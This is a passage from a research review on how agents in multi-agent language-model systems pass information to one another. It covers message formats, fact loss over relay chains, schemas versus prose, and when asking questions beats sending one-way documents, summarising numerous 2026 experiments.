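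Mieczkowski and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the message format. MetaGPT settles its plan before any code runs, so the engineer cannot change it after discovering the actual bugs. MetaGPT also put files where the architect's design placed them instead of where the task required them. This happened partly because MetaGPT is designed to write new programs, while the tasks involved existing files. The free-form team also had the advantage that each agent received the latest test results at the start of every round.

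They also tested the effect of a fixed plan more directly. Their system, LATTE, keeps a shared record of each subtask's owner, status and prerequisites, and agents can add to the record as they learn more. LATTE's accuracy averaged 79.7% but fell to 57.6% when the researchers froze the record after the planning stage. The frozen version also prevented the lead agent from reassigning work when another agent got stuck, so the fixed plan may not explain the whole drop. On the library extension, where the agents knew all the required functions in advance, both versions scored 40%.

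LATTE was more accurate than the free-form team, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, its agents overwrote each other's work only about 4 times per trial, compared with 35 for the free-form team. A structured record can therefore help agents coordinate, provided they can revise it when the plan turns out to be wrong.

### Do diagrams make better messages?

*RealBench* (2026) comes closest to testing the diagrams. In it, models write a whole code repository from a design. The design includes package diagrams, which show how the parts of the program fit together, and class diagrams, which add details such as data structures and functions. Without the class diagrams, the share of tests that the code passed fell sharply, in some cases to zero.

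The models clearly used the information in the class diagrams, but the experiment cannot show that they needed it as a diagram. Testing that would require giving another group of models the same details in sentences. The diagrams were also given as part of the task, whereas in MetaGPT the architect has to produce them from another agent's document and can make mistakes.

Language models write syntactically valid diagrams more reliably than correct ones. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review, describes a study in which even GPT-3.5 consistently wrote sequence diagrams without syntax errors. The review also describes a separate tool that researchers built to check whether a diagram matches the requirements. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) reports that generated diagrams frequently have unsupported, missing or contradictory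 elements. That paper also cites a study of 28 real requirements documents in which the sequence diagrams followed the notation reasonably well but were much less complete and correct when the requirements were ambiguous.

The request for customer records is ambiguous in this way. An architect who forgot that customers can share a name could draw a valid diagram in which the page sends `delete("Ana Ruiz")` to the store. An engineer who followed the diagram exactly would write a program that deletes both customers named Ana Ruiz.

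## What changes when only the message format changes

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, June 2026) varies only the format of the message and keeps the facts, the model and the task the same. Hong and colleagues did not isolate format this way for MetaGPT's documents. With a strong model, the format made almost no difference. With a weak model it mattered a great deal, but carefully worded prose, rather than a structured format, kept the most facts over six hops.

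### Twelve facts, six hops, five formats

A program built each brief from templates, so Zeng knew which twelve facts it contained. A brief about software lists an owner, a reviewer, an on-call contact, a deadline, an old and a new port, a budget, the version of a component to use, and the percentage of users who get the release first. It also states which step must come before another, when the release may happen, and that nobody may roll back the database schema.

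At each hop, an agent rewrote the complete message in one of five formats. For the invented brief about moving a service, they might look like this:

| Format | Part of the message |
|---|---|
| Free prose | Dana is moving the service from port 8080 to 9090. |
| Precision-instructed prose | Dana owns the move from port 8080 to port 9090, which must finish within five days. |
| JSON | `"quantities": {"old port": 8080, "new port": 9090}` |
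| Triples | `(service, old port, 8080)` |
| Key–value lines | `old_port: 8080` |

Precision-instructed prose is ordinary language written under an instruction to keep every fact, name and number exact. JSON is a standard text format for data with named fields, or keys. Zeng's version has the six keys shown earlier, from title to prohibitions, and is the only one of the five formats with a fixed set of keys.

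The strong model was DeepSeek-v4-flash. The weak one was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model run in compressed form on a single consumer graphics card.

Zeng scored the messages in two ways. In the first, a grader model saw only the message and twelve questions, one for each fact, and had to answer "unknown" if the message did not contain the answer. A program then compared the grader's answers with the original facts, and recall is the share the grader got right. In the second, a program searched the message for the original wording of each fact.

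The two scores catch different errors. The grader's answers would reveal swapped port numbers, but the search would not. If an agent wrote "5 days" instead of "five days", the search could miss a fact that any reader would understand. Neither score is a good test of whether an instruction has been weakened. A grader asked whether the brief prohibits a rollback might still answer "yes" after "must not" had become "should avoid".

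### A strong model loses almost nothing

With the strong model, recall after six hops was at least 0.973 in every format. The table below gives recall after six hops on the 50 briefs that Zeng used to compare the two models. The last column counts the tokens that the model generated while working out its reply, which the user pays for but the next agent never sees.

| Format | Recall after six hops | Hidden reasoning tokens per hop |
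|---|---|---|
| Precision-instructed prose | 1.000 | 139 |
| Free prose | 0.998 | 86 |
| JSON | 0.997 | 574 |
| Triples | 0.985 | 355 |
| Key–value lines | 0.977 | 329 |

The best and worst formats differed by about a quarter of a fact per brief. Most of the small loss happened at the first rewriting. Retelling alone therefore does not explain the collapse in Ao and colleagues' prose relays, where agents had to transform the content.

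The formats differed more in token use. Precision-instructed prose used 26% fewer message tokens than JSON, and about 63% fewer tokens counting hidden reasoning. Zeng also gave the strong model extra work at each hop, which raised the cost of generating the messages by 24% to 53% but changed recall by no more than 1.8 points in either direction.

A partial repeat with another strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, gave similar results. Zeng's budget ran out before the repeat was finished, leaving 66 to 76 complete chains per format, which Zeng scored only by searching for the original wording. JSON and precision-instructed prose both kept at least 99.5% of the facts after six hops. Only free prose kept losing facts along the chain, and it fell only from 96.4% to 95.1%. Key–value lines lost more than 9% by the end of the first hop and then stayed level.

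When a capable model has to pass on a short brief in full, these results show little information loss for a schema to prevent. They also suggest that instructing the model to be exact provides most of a schema's benefit with less overhead.

### Encoding loss and drift

With the weak model, recall after six hops ranged from 0.612 to 0.817, depending on the format. To explain the differences, Zeng separates encoding loss, which occurs when an agent first puts the brief into the format, from drift, which occurs as later agents rewrite the message.

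| Weak model | JSON | Precision-instructed prose |
|---|---|---|
| Recall after the first hop | 0.800 | 0.962 |
| Encoding loss | 20.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Drift over the next five hops | 4.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Recall after six hops | 0.753 | 0.817 |

JSON lost about 2.4 of the twelve facts at the first hop and only about half a fact over the next five. Prose written under instructions to be precise lost about half a fact at the first hop and 1.7 over the later hops. Free prose drifted the most of the three formats, by 21.8 points.

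A likely reason is that the first agent has to sort twelve facts into six fields, which is hard for a small model, while later agents can copy a message that is already sorted. In prose, the first agent can stay close to the wording of the brief, but every later agent rewrites the message and may lose information.

Some of the 20-point encoding loss may come from the grader. Zeng did not test how well it answered the questions from the original brief, so it may have had trouble reading some formats. But the search for exact wording, which involves no grader, also found a large loss:

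| Weak model | Original wording present after hop 1 | After hop 6 | Points lost between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-instructed prose | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| Key–value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

By this measure, free prose did better than JSON after the first handoff but much worse by the last, so testing only one handoff would have led to the wrong choice of format for a longer chain.

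The table is also evidence against the general claim that structure helps. Triples and key–value lines are structured, yet both ended below free prose, and triples lost the most after the first hop. Only the format with fixed keys resisted drift well, so this experiment provides only one example in favor of schemas.

JSON might overtake precision-instructed prose as well. It was 16.2 points behind after the first hop, and over the next five hops the gap shrank by (14.5 − 4.7) / 5, or 1.96 points per hop. If both kept losing facts at these rates, JSON would catch up 16.2 / 1.96 ≈ 8.3 hops after the first, shortly after hop 9.

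Zeng's chains stopped at hop 6, so the crossing point is a guess, and it depends on the method. The same calculation with the exact-wording scores puts it just before hop 7. Zeng also fitted a curve in which the odds of keeping a fact, rather than recall itself, change at a steady rate, and extending that curve puts the crossing between hops 7 and 8. If drift in prose slows down, as it did in Ghafouri and Ferrara's hundred-hop chains, the crossing could come much later or never. Even at hop 6, it is uncertain which format was ahead. Prose led by 6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 point behind to 13.0 ahead.

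Zeng advises choosing the format to suit the weakest model in the chain, with precision-instructed prose for short chains or strong models and JSON for long chains of weak models. Zeng also suggests, but has not tested, having a strong model write the first JSON message and weaker ones relay it. If the strong model lost almost nothing and the weak ones drifted by 4.7 points as before, about 95% of the facts would survive six hops.

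It is also unclear how strong a model must be before the format stops mattering. The two models differ in family, size, compression and the software that ran them, and no model of intermediate strength was tested. The weak model is tiny by current standards, but designers do use small models to save money on steps that look routine, such as relaying a message.

### A wrong name travels as well as the right one

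To test whether any format would correct an error or make it spread, Zeng took chains run by the weak model and made two copies of the message at hop 3. In one copy, Zeng replaced the owner's name with one that appeared nowhere in the brief, for example changing Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov. The weak model then relayed both copies for three more hops. The analysis covers only the chains in which the correct name had survived to hop 3, 28 to 37 per format.

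The wrong name was still in the message at hop 6 in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In the unaltered copies, the right name survived in 86% to 100% of chains. The two rates differed by only a few points within each format, so structured messages preserved the wrong name about as reliably as the right one. An agent that has only the message cannot know that the owner was Felix Okafor and not Hassan Petrov, and either name satisfies a required owner field.

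The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts in any format. The confidence intervals rule out any average harm in JSON and average harm of more than 3 points in triples, but they are consistent with harm of up to 6 points in precision-instructed prose, 10 in key–value lines and 13 in free prose.

Zeng points out that an owner's name is an easy case because nothing else in the brief depends on it, so an error in the name can't affect other details or be noticed by comparison with them. If a brief gave both a start date and a deadline, an error could put the deadline before the start date. A careful agent might notice the contradiction, or it might "correct" the start date and make things worse. Zeng's agents also only passed the message on, whereas agents in a working system act on errors and build further work on them.

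In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent acts on a wrong entry. Their messages included a private fact, such as an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and a field that listed who was allowed to know it. With correct entries, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek-R1-32B revealed the fact in any of 48 trials. When the researchers reversed the permissions, GPT-5-mini revealed it in 44 trials and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 38, close to the rates with no restriction. Leaks increased with the share of wrong labels, from two or three with 5% wrong to 11 and 15 with 30% wrong.

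### Restrictions, nested conditions and long tables

Zeng's briefs are short lists of separate facts. Several studies from the second half of 2026 compare formats on other material, and the same format does not perform best in all of them.

Wang and colleagues studied restrictions on how a fact may be used, such as "for the scheduler only" or "do not include in the final report". They wrote 36 scenarios with two such restrictions each, and had models pass on the information once in each of five ways. A judge model scored each restriction from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved).

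| Handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended summary | 0.976 | 0.781 |
| Short summary | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| Summary with an instruction to keep restrictions | 0.959 | 0.949 |
| Template with fixed sections | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Schema with typed fields | 0.938 | 0.834 |

The schema had a field for restrictions, but it preserved them less well than prose with a suitable instruction. The difference was equivalent to losing one or two more of the 72 restrictions with GPT-5-mini, and about eight more with DeepSeek-R1-32B. This looks like Zeng's encoding loss in a much larger model. But the template did at least as well as the instruction, so a lighter structure may avoid the problem.

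Length mattered more than format. When the handoff had to fit into 25 words, the scores for restrictions fell to 0.690 and 0.580, while the scores for ordinary facts stayed above 0.97. Sun and colleagues did find far fewer weakened conditions when compression kept a schema, but the two procedures they compared also differed in other ways.

Wang and colleagues also continued 12 of the scenarios for three hops. When each agent received and rewrote the whole previous message, the scores for restrictions fell only modestly, and the drop could have been due to chance. When each agent could recall only part of the message, the scores fell by 0.381 with GPT-5-mini and 0.277 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Rewriting a complete message also did relatively little harm in Zeng's chains.

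Structure has a clearer advantage when conditions are nested. The sentence "The release needs approval from security or legal and finance" could mean that finance must always approve, or that security's approval alone is enough. Brackets or nested fields would show which is meant. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with arithmetic in *The Communication Bottleneck*. One model described an expression such as (*A* + *B*) × *C* in a word problem, without mathematical notation, and another model tried to recover the expression. The researchers tested every pairing of 16 models on 2,450 expressions. The best pair, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, succeeded 92.9% of the time.

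For comparison, a program wrote the same expressions in JSON and in a bracket notation. Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 85% to 88% of the expressions from these versions, 18 to 20 percentage points more than from the best prose descriptions. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did about equally badly with the structured notations and with prose.

This comparison is biased towards structure in two ways. A program wrote the structured versions without error, so they had no encoding loss, and the rules stopped the prose writers from using brackets. The result still shows that moderately sized readers can recover nested content more reliably from a correct structure than from good prose. The writer was also the main source of error. In at least 73.6% of the failures, none of the 16 readers could recover the expression from the description.

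Zeng's near-perfect scores may not extend to longer messages either. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, tested a travel assistant in which Gemini 2.5 Flash received a table of flights and had to write out the rows that matched a request, such as "only afternoon departures", with output that followed a schema. The share of entirely correct answers fell from 83% when the original table had five rows to 6% when it had 100.

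The collapse is partly due to scoring. A message that keeps 99% of its facts scores 0.99 under Zeng's measure, but an answer with one altered field fails under Hoang's. If every five rows had an independent 83% chance of being right, a table of 100 rows would be entirely right only 0.83²⁰, or about 2%, of the time. So the model may have made errors at a fairly steady rate, and a longer table gave it more chances to make one. Stronger models could handle longer tables. GPT-4o-mini broke down with fewer than ten rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle up to about 200.

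The strict score is the one that matters to someone booking a flight. The data could be wrong even when the format was valid. In the version of the assistant that customers use, the model only chooses the filter, and a program selects and delivers the rows. That version was right in all 93 runs of the same test.

### When agents do more than pass facts on

Zeng's agents had instructions to keep everything. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied pipelines that solve mathematics problems in stages, where the first stage often condenses the problem and later stages see only the previous message. The study separately varied the instructions on what to pass on (just the quantities and the question, or those plus "every relationship stated between them") and how to format it (a structured list or plain prose).

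They measured the loss as the number of points by which accuracy improved when the later stages could also read the original problem. With the model gemma-3-12B, on a set of 200 competition-style problems, the losses were:

| Content to pass on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

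The format made little difference when the model was instructed to include the relationships between quantities, but a large difference when it was not. For example, a problem might say that a shop sold 30 hats, twice as many red as blue. A list of quantities could reduce this to "30" and "2", while even a short sentence would probably mention that there were twice as many red hats as blue. The model could have included the relationship in the list, but nothing in the instruction prompted it to.

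On the competition-style problems, the loss across nine models was about 5 points larger with lists than with prose, and seven of the nine did worse with lists. On school-level word problems with large numbers, the format made little difference for three of the four models tested. The lists had no fixed fields, so these results are evidence about lists in general, not about a schema with a field for relationships. Bu and colleagues also found that asking for the relationships reduced the loss from lists in all nine models on the competition-style problems.

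*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) compared message formats by how well teams of agents completed whole tasks. The teams answered questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, and solved programming problems. Their messages were free-form, had a few prescribed slots, or followed a JSON-style format with a limited choice of values. Bai and Shi then used two automatic methods to improve the agents' instructions.

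| Message format | Average score with the initial instructions | After the first method | After the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Prescribed slots | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Fully structured | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Structured messages started 3.2 points behind but improved more. Bai and Shi suggest that a shared structure helps improvements in one agent's instructions benefit the other agents. If so, a comparison with untuned instructions could underrate structured messages.

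The differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. In one of the four arrangements averaged, the agents work separately and vote without exchanging messages, yet their scores on the Wikipedia questions still ranged from 20 to 28 across formats. Either the format changed how each agent answered, or the scores vary by several points by chance. In both cases, the averages cannot show how much information the messages carried.

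The results of Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026), in *CypherMAS*, are more favourable to free-form messages. Each of 25 agents held an encrypted text that only one distant agent could decode. The agents could talk only to their neighbours, so they had to pass each text along to the right agent and pass the decoded version back. In one condition they used typed messages with fixed fields, and in the other they wrote whatever they liked. These are the shares of agents that got their text back decoded, averaged over three runs:

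| Model | Line of agents: typed | Line of agents: free-form | Ring of agents: typed | Ring of agents: free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 96% | 75% | 93% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma4-31B | 85% | 87% | 89% | 77% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36% | 37% | 57% | 47% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strong model in Zeng's relays, succeeded in the ring 69% of the time with typed messages and 99% with free-form ones. The smallest models almost always failed in lines and rings, whatever the format.

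This tests delivery as much as copying, since an agent can fail by sending an intact text to the wrong neighbour or by forgetting a request. The typed format may also have lacked a useful field. As Kostromin and colleagues describe it, the message for forwarding a text has fields for its owner, the encrypted text and the next agent along the route, but none for the agent that can decode it. An agent writing freely could add "this is for Dave".

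## What a message must contain, and when asking works better

An agent can fill in every field of a message correctly and still leave out what the next agent needs. Hong and colleagues claim that their documents contain all necessary information, but this assumes that whoever designs or writes a document knows what its reader will need. Chu and Shen divide this assumption into three requirements: the message must contain enough information for the decision (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant facts (selection), and the receiver must use them correctly (utilization).

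These requirements were tested on small artificial tasks for which the best possible answer could be calculated. When agents sent facts, a program copied them into the message unchanged, so any error had to come from which facts the agents chose to send or from how the reader used them.

### Accurate reports that settle nothing

Suppose one agent knows whether a customer ordered connector type A or B, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely to be ordered, and equally likely to arrive. A third agent has to decide whether the delivery matches the order.

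If the messages are "ordered A" and "delivered B", the third agent can tell that the order and the delivery don't match. Suppose each agent instead reports the probability of a match. The agent with the order knows that the customer wanted A, but A and B are equally likely to have arrived, so it correctly reports 50%. It would also report 50% if the customer had ordered B. The agent with the delivery reports 50% for the same reason. Both reports are accurate, but together they have zero mutual information with the answer, while the ordered and delivered types together provide the full one bit.

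Each agent sent a conclusion instead of its evidence, which meant something only when combined with what the other agent knew. A required field for the probability of a match would therefore not help.

In a harder version, the delivery also had to meet the order's capacity and temperature requirements. Chu and Shen combined the agents' probabilities by formula and got 44 of 60 cases (73%) right. A reader given the underlying facts got all 60 right. Always answering "no" would do about as well as the formula if each rating has two levels and the higher one meets a requirement at either level. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations would then be compatible, so "no" would be right 72% of the time.

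Probabilities can be enough in other tasks. In one, three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty, and all three also see an inspection result that is right 75% of the time. Suppose that all of these indicate a fault, and that a fault was as likely as not to begin with. The inspection makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. Each agent's own sensor multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each agent reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports would count the inspection three times, so the formula divides by 3 twice:

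> 7 × 7 × 7 / (3 × 3) ≈ 38 to 1, or about 97%

Each sensor reading is evidence of a fault whatever the other sensors show, so an agent loses nothing by reporting only a probability. An agent that combined these reports would calculate the same probability as one that saw every reading.

### Choosing what to send

Chu and Shen's third task is a lookup. One agent has a manual that lists, for each of 16 or 64 error codes, whether the machine needs service. Another agent knows which code has come up. The messages in each case could total at most 64 tokens.

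When the agent with the manual had to write without knowing the code, it could fit only seven entries in its message. These included the right one in 29 of 100 cases, and the reader had to guess in the rest. The reader still answered 74 cases correctly, helped by the rule that exactly half of the codes need service. If it saw mostly "yes" entries, it could lean towards "no" for a missing code. When the other agent first named the code, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly, using an average of 28 tokens.

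Asking worked better because the agent with the manual learned which code the reader needed. When that agent knew the code from the start, a single message also gave 100 correct answers. If it doesn't know the code, a reliable one-way message must grow in proportion to the manual. A question naming one of 64 codes takes 6 bits and the answer takes 1, and doubling the manual adds only one bit to the question.

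A compact encoding removed the advantage of asking. A program wrote the manual as a string of hexadecimal digits in an agreed order, each standing for four entries. Even with 64 entries, the whole manual and the code took at most 33 tokens, and the reader answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. When the limit was raised to 1,024 tokens, everything also fit in the ordinary format, and all 100 answers were correct. Asking first therefore helped only when the message could not hold all the facts that might matter.

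Models also made poor use of the space they had. When they chose the entries themselves, Qwen3.5-9B sent 2.8 on average and Qwen3.5-27B sent 4.9, so the right entry reached the reader in only 10 and 19 cases. In the connector task, agents that took turns got 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right, compared with all 60 when each chose its facts independently. When agents took turns, the first speaker had a smaller allowance and was advised to send at most two facts, although three mattered. The temperature requirement was missing from most conversations.

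Sometimes an agent does not realise that others lack what it knows. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of agents decisions such as where to evacuate a town. In that example, every agent knows that West City has hotels with supplies. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

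Across 15 models available in 2025, groups in which each agent held only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The groups could talk freely, but they tended to agree on the option supported by the facts they all shared before the other facts came up. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 3.7% of the time, but this rose to 92.6% when a program added everything each agent knew to its first message.

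Telling the agents to share everything worked less well. On three tasks, it brought GPT-4.1's accuracy to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% for a single agent with all the facts. Structuring the conversation, without imposing a schema on the messages, worked better. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the evidence before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, even though no agent had to disclose everything.

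### Using what arrives

A model can answer incorrectly even when a message contains all the information it needs. When Chu and Shen extended the manual to 1,024 entries, the hexadecimal version fitted into about 250 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens. It answered all 25 when they raised the limit to 32,768, so the message had contained the necessary information.

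With the smaller reasoning allowance, asking first also gave 25 correct answers, with only 28 tokens of messages. But it took three model calls instead of one and about 42,600 tokens of total processing instead of 5,100, so a short exchange can require much more processing than a long message.

Asking also fails if the question never arrives. With the small model Gemma-4-E4B, the agent that knew the error code left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message. Asking first gave 35 correct answers, slightly fewer than the 37 from one-way messages. The answer was right in all 16 cases where both the code and its entry reached the reader.

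A receiver may also reject a correct answer. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studies search systems in which a lead agent sends questions to a helper. In one case, the helper correctly gave 2016 as the publication year of the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*, but the lead agent treated 2022 as the correct year and rejected the helper's answer. In another, the helper could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. Unless the helper reports such a failure, the lead agent cannot tell whether the page lacked the answer or was never read.

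### Five ways to pass on an agent's output

*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared five common ways of turning an agent's output into a message. It used Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two arrangements. In the split-evidence arrangement, two agents each received half of the paragraphs needed to answer a question and had to exchange what they found. In the pipeline, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in order on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

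| What the next agent receives | Split evidence | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Full output, including reasoning | Not the best | Most tokens, and behind the best |
| Output written without extended reasoning | Good | Weak |
| Conclusion only | Weak | Fairly good |
| Brief summary | Varied by model | Varied by model |
| Work product only, such as the plan | Often the most accurate, but about three times the tokens | Good with larger models, weaker with the smallest |

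No option was best in every setting because the receivers needed different things. In the pipeline, the refiner knows from the order of roles what to do with a critique, so a bare conclusion can be enough. An agent with half the evidence also needs to know what its partner found and what is still missing. Switching off extended reasoning did little harm when agents only had to find and report a fact, but it hurt the planner and the critic, whose work depended on reasoning. Sending only the work product used so many tokens because the conversations lasted more turns. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents had lost the cues they normally use to decide when to stop.

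PACT is a proposed message format with three fields. The action is what the sender did or what the receiver should do next, the state is the evidence behind it, and the result is the output. The sender can still reason at length, but the reasoning stays out of the shared history.

In one PACT example, the task is to determine whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. An agent sends about 480 tokens without PACT, most of them deliberation, and about 40 with it. The shorter message is a structured document that also serves as a question. Its action field contains a request for the founding year of *First for Women*, its state field contains the quoted sentence that dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844, and its result field contains that year and, again, what is missing.

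The table below compares PACT with two free-form alternatives, one in which agents read the full message history and one in which they read only the latest message. The question-answering rows use HotpotQA, scored by how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The pipeline rows give average accuracy on four tests. Average tokens per problem are in brackets.

| Task and model size | Free-form, full history | Free-form, latest message | PACT |
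|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8B | 59.5 (9,384) | 68.6 (7,281) | 69.9 (6,704) |
| HotpotQA, 14B | 45.8 (8,652) | 54.8 (6,782) | 56.8 (5,996) |
| HotpotQA, 32B | 50.1 (8,857) | 54.2 (5,871) | 61.5 (4,821) |
| Pipeline, 8B | 61.1 (26,884) | 67.2 (28,191) | 69.5 (24,187) |
| Pipeline, 14B | 66.2 (24,805) | 68.7 (21,874) | 71.2 (19,759) |
| Pipeline, 32B | 68.0 (32,762) | 71.8 (21,939) | 73.7 (19,083) |

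PACT had the best score and the lowest token count in every row, but much of the gain may have nothing to do with fields. In five of the six rows, agents that read only the latest free-form message (middle column) achieved at least half of PACT's improvement over the full history. The HotpotQA scores also need some caution because the larger models scored lower than the smallest with all three methods, which suggests that the score partly reflects how the models word their answers.

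Huang and colleagues also removed fields one at a time, using the 8B model on HotpotQA. The score fell from 69.9 to 64.9 without the action, to 65.2 without the state, and to 64.3 with only the result. Sending only the result also raised total token use by 13%, even though each message contained less. This is good evidence that the receiver needed the request and the evidence as well as the answer.

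PACT changes both what a message contains and how long it is, so its results are not evidence that the fact and the request had to be in fields. An agent could write "*Arthur's Magazine* started in 1844; please find out when *First for Women* started", which is just as short and contains the same fact and request. Isolating the effect of structure would require comparing PACT with prose of that kind.

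Huang and colleagues then added PACT to OpenHands and SWE-agent, two systems that repair real software, both running on Qwen3-14B. OpenHands solved 115 of 500 tasks with PACT and 97 without, and used 10% fewer tokens per solved task. SWE-agent solved 121 with PACT and 128 without, but used half as many input tokens and 47% fewer tokens per solved task. Either change in the number of solved tasks could be due to chance, so the token savings are the firmer result.

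This test was also more about what an agent keeps from its own earlier turns than about what it tells another agent. A program deleted the agent's old prose but left the three fields, the commands and their full results, so the agent could still read the original evidence, which a receiver in a relay chain cannot do.

### When a question is worth its cost

A question is useful only if the answer could change what somebody does. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) applies this rule to a sender that can question the receiver before writing. Suppose the sender can choose between a short note and a full brief, and 30% of receivers lack the background the note assumes. The brief takes any receiver 2 units of effort. The note takes no effort for a receiver with the background and 10 units for one without it, or 3 on average. Without asking, the sender should choose the brief. If it asks first,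 it can send the note to the 70% who have the background and the brief to the rest, which reduces the average effort to 0.6 units. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 1.4 units of effort.

If an uninformed receiver lost only 1 unit by getting the note, the sender should send it to everyone. The receiver's answer would then be useless, however much it revealed, because it wouldn't change what the sender does.

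*Ask on Demand* (2026) tests selective asking with three agents that work separately on the same task. An agent that gets stuck can write a request with three fields: what it needs, what it already knows, and what it will decide from the answer. In the invented brief about moving a service, the agent might need to know whether anything still uses port 8080, already know that two settings files are up to date, and plan to close the port if nothing uses it. A small trained model approves or rejects the request. If it approves, the system finds the other agent whose records best match the request, and a model writes a reply that quotes those records.

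On 120 AppWorld tasks, the agents solved 53.9% without communicating, 54.7% when they shared findings periodically, and 62.8% when they could ask. When every request was approved, they solved only 56.7%, so indiscriminate asking lost most of the benefit. These figures are averages of three runs that varied by several points. With a much smaller model, a shared memory did about as well as asking (31.4% and 31.1%). With asking, nobody has to guess in advance which discoveries will matter. The reply also comes from the original record, which avoids the repeated compression that Liu found damaging.

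In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a step for asking questions when one agent hands work to another. They examined 824 agent logs and classified the errors in the messages. Missing details made up 29.1% of the errors, corrupted results 36.8%, and confusion over what a name or variable referred to 27.3%. The rest involved agents with the wrong skills for the job. They then trained a small model to read each message and decide whether to ask about it, whom to ask and what to say.

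Asking for clarification raised average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 points across four multi-agent systems. One question resolved 82.5% of the missing details but only 58.3% of the confused references, presumably because it is easier to ask for a missing number than to notice that two agents use one name for different things. The measure is lenient, since it counts an error as resolved when the model does not ask again. Some of the gain may come from having another model check the work.

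ChatDev's clarifying dialogue lets a programmer ask questions in the middle of a task, but a client may not be available then. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, had coding agents interview a simulated client about an incomplete request and then build the software without further contact. The 100 tasks came from real freelance jobs. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67 of them. After the interviews, it scored 87.5% on questions about what the clients wanted, so it started building with some requirements missing or misunderstood. In the original conversations with clients, about 69% of the requirements that emerged after the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. An early interview would catch many of these, but a developer who could never ask again might miss the rest.

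Asking can also make the result worse. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could ask a simulated developer who knew the right answer up to three questions, or up to ten. It then wrote a fuller description of the task, which a second model turned into a specification that a computer could check. With GPT-5.6 as the second model, the share of correct specifications rose by up to 6.3 percentage points, to 65.6%. With Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the share fell whether the limit was three questions or ten. Asking brought in new information but also added a handoff, because the second model received the rewritten description instead of the original. Sending both might have kept the benefit of the questions without the risk of losing information in the rewrite.

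### When a document is enough

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested one-way documents on interrupted programming work. They stopped a coding agent at 181 points and had another agent take over. The new agent received either the files alone or the files plus the full log of the first agent's actions, free-form notes, or structured notes with fields for changed files, test results, uncertainties and what to verify. It could not ask the first agent anything.

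| Agent taking over | Files only | Full log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The free-form and structured notes were almost the same length and led to almost the same share of solved tasks. The full log did best with all three models, so both kinds of notes probably left out something useful. However, the log made the first prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with 10,000 for the notes. The notes mainly saved work. With Qwen, the median number of steps fell from 99 with only the files to 53 with free-form notes and 55 with structured ones.

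The agents did as well as they did without asking questions partly because they could open the files and run the tests. A one-way document can be enough when the receiver can look up what the sender left out. It can also be enough when the sender knows what the receiver has to decide and the relevant facts fit in the document. The brief about moving a service nearly meets this second condition, because anyone who does the job will need the two port numbers, the deadline and the approval.

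The receiver needs to be able to ask questions when the full record is too long to send or to read reliably and the relevant facts depend on something that only the receiver knows or that it will discover only during the work, such as an error code that appears halfway through the move. The questions must also reach somebody who still has the answer. In a relay chain, that may be only the first agent or whoever wrote the brief.

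## What fixed formats cost

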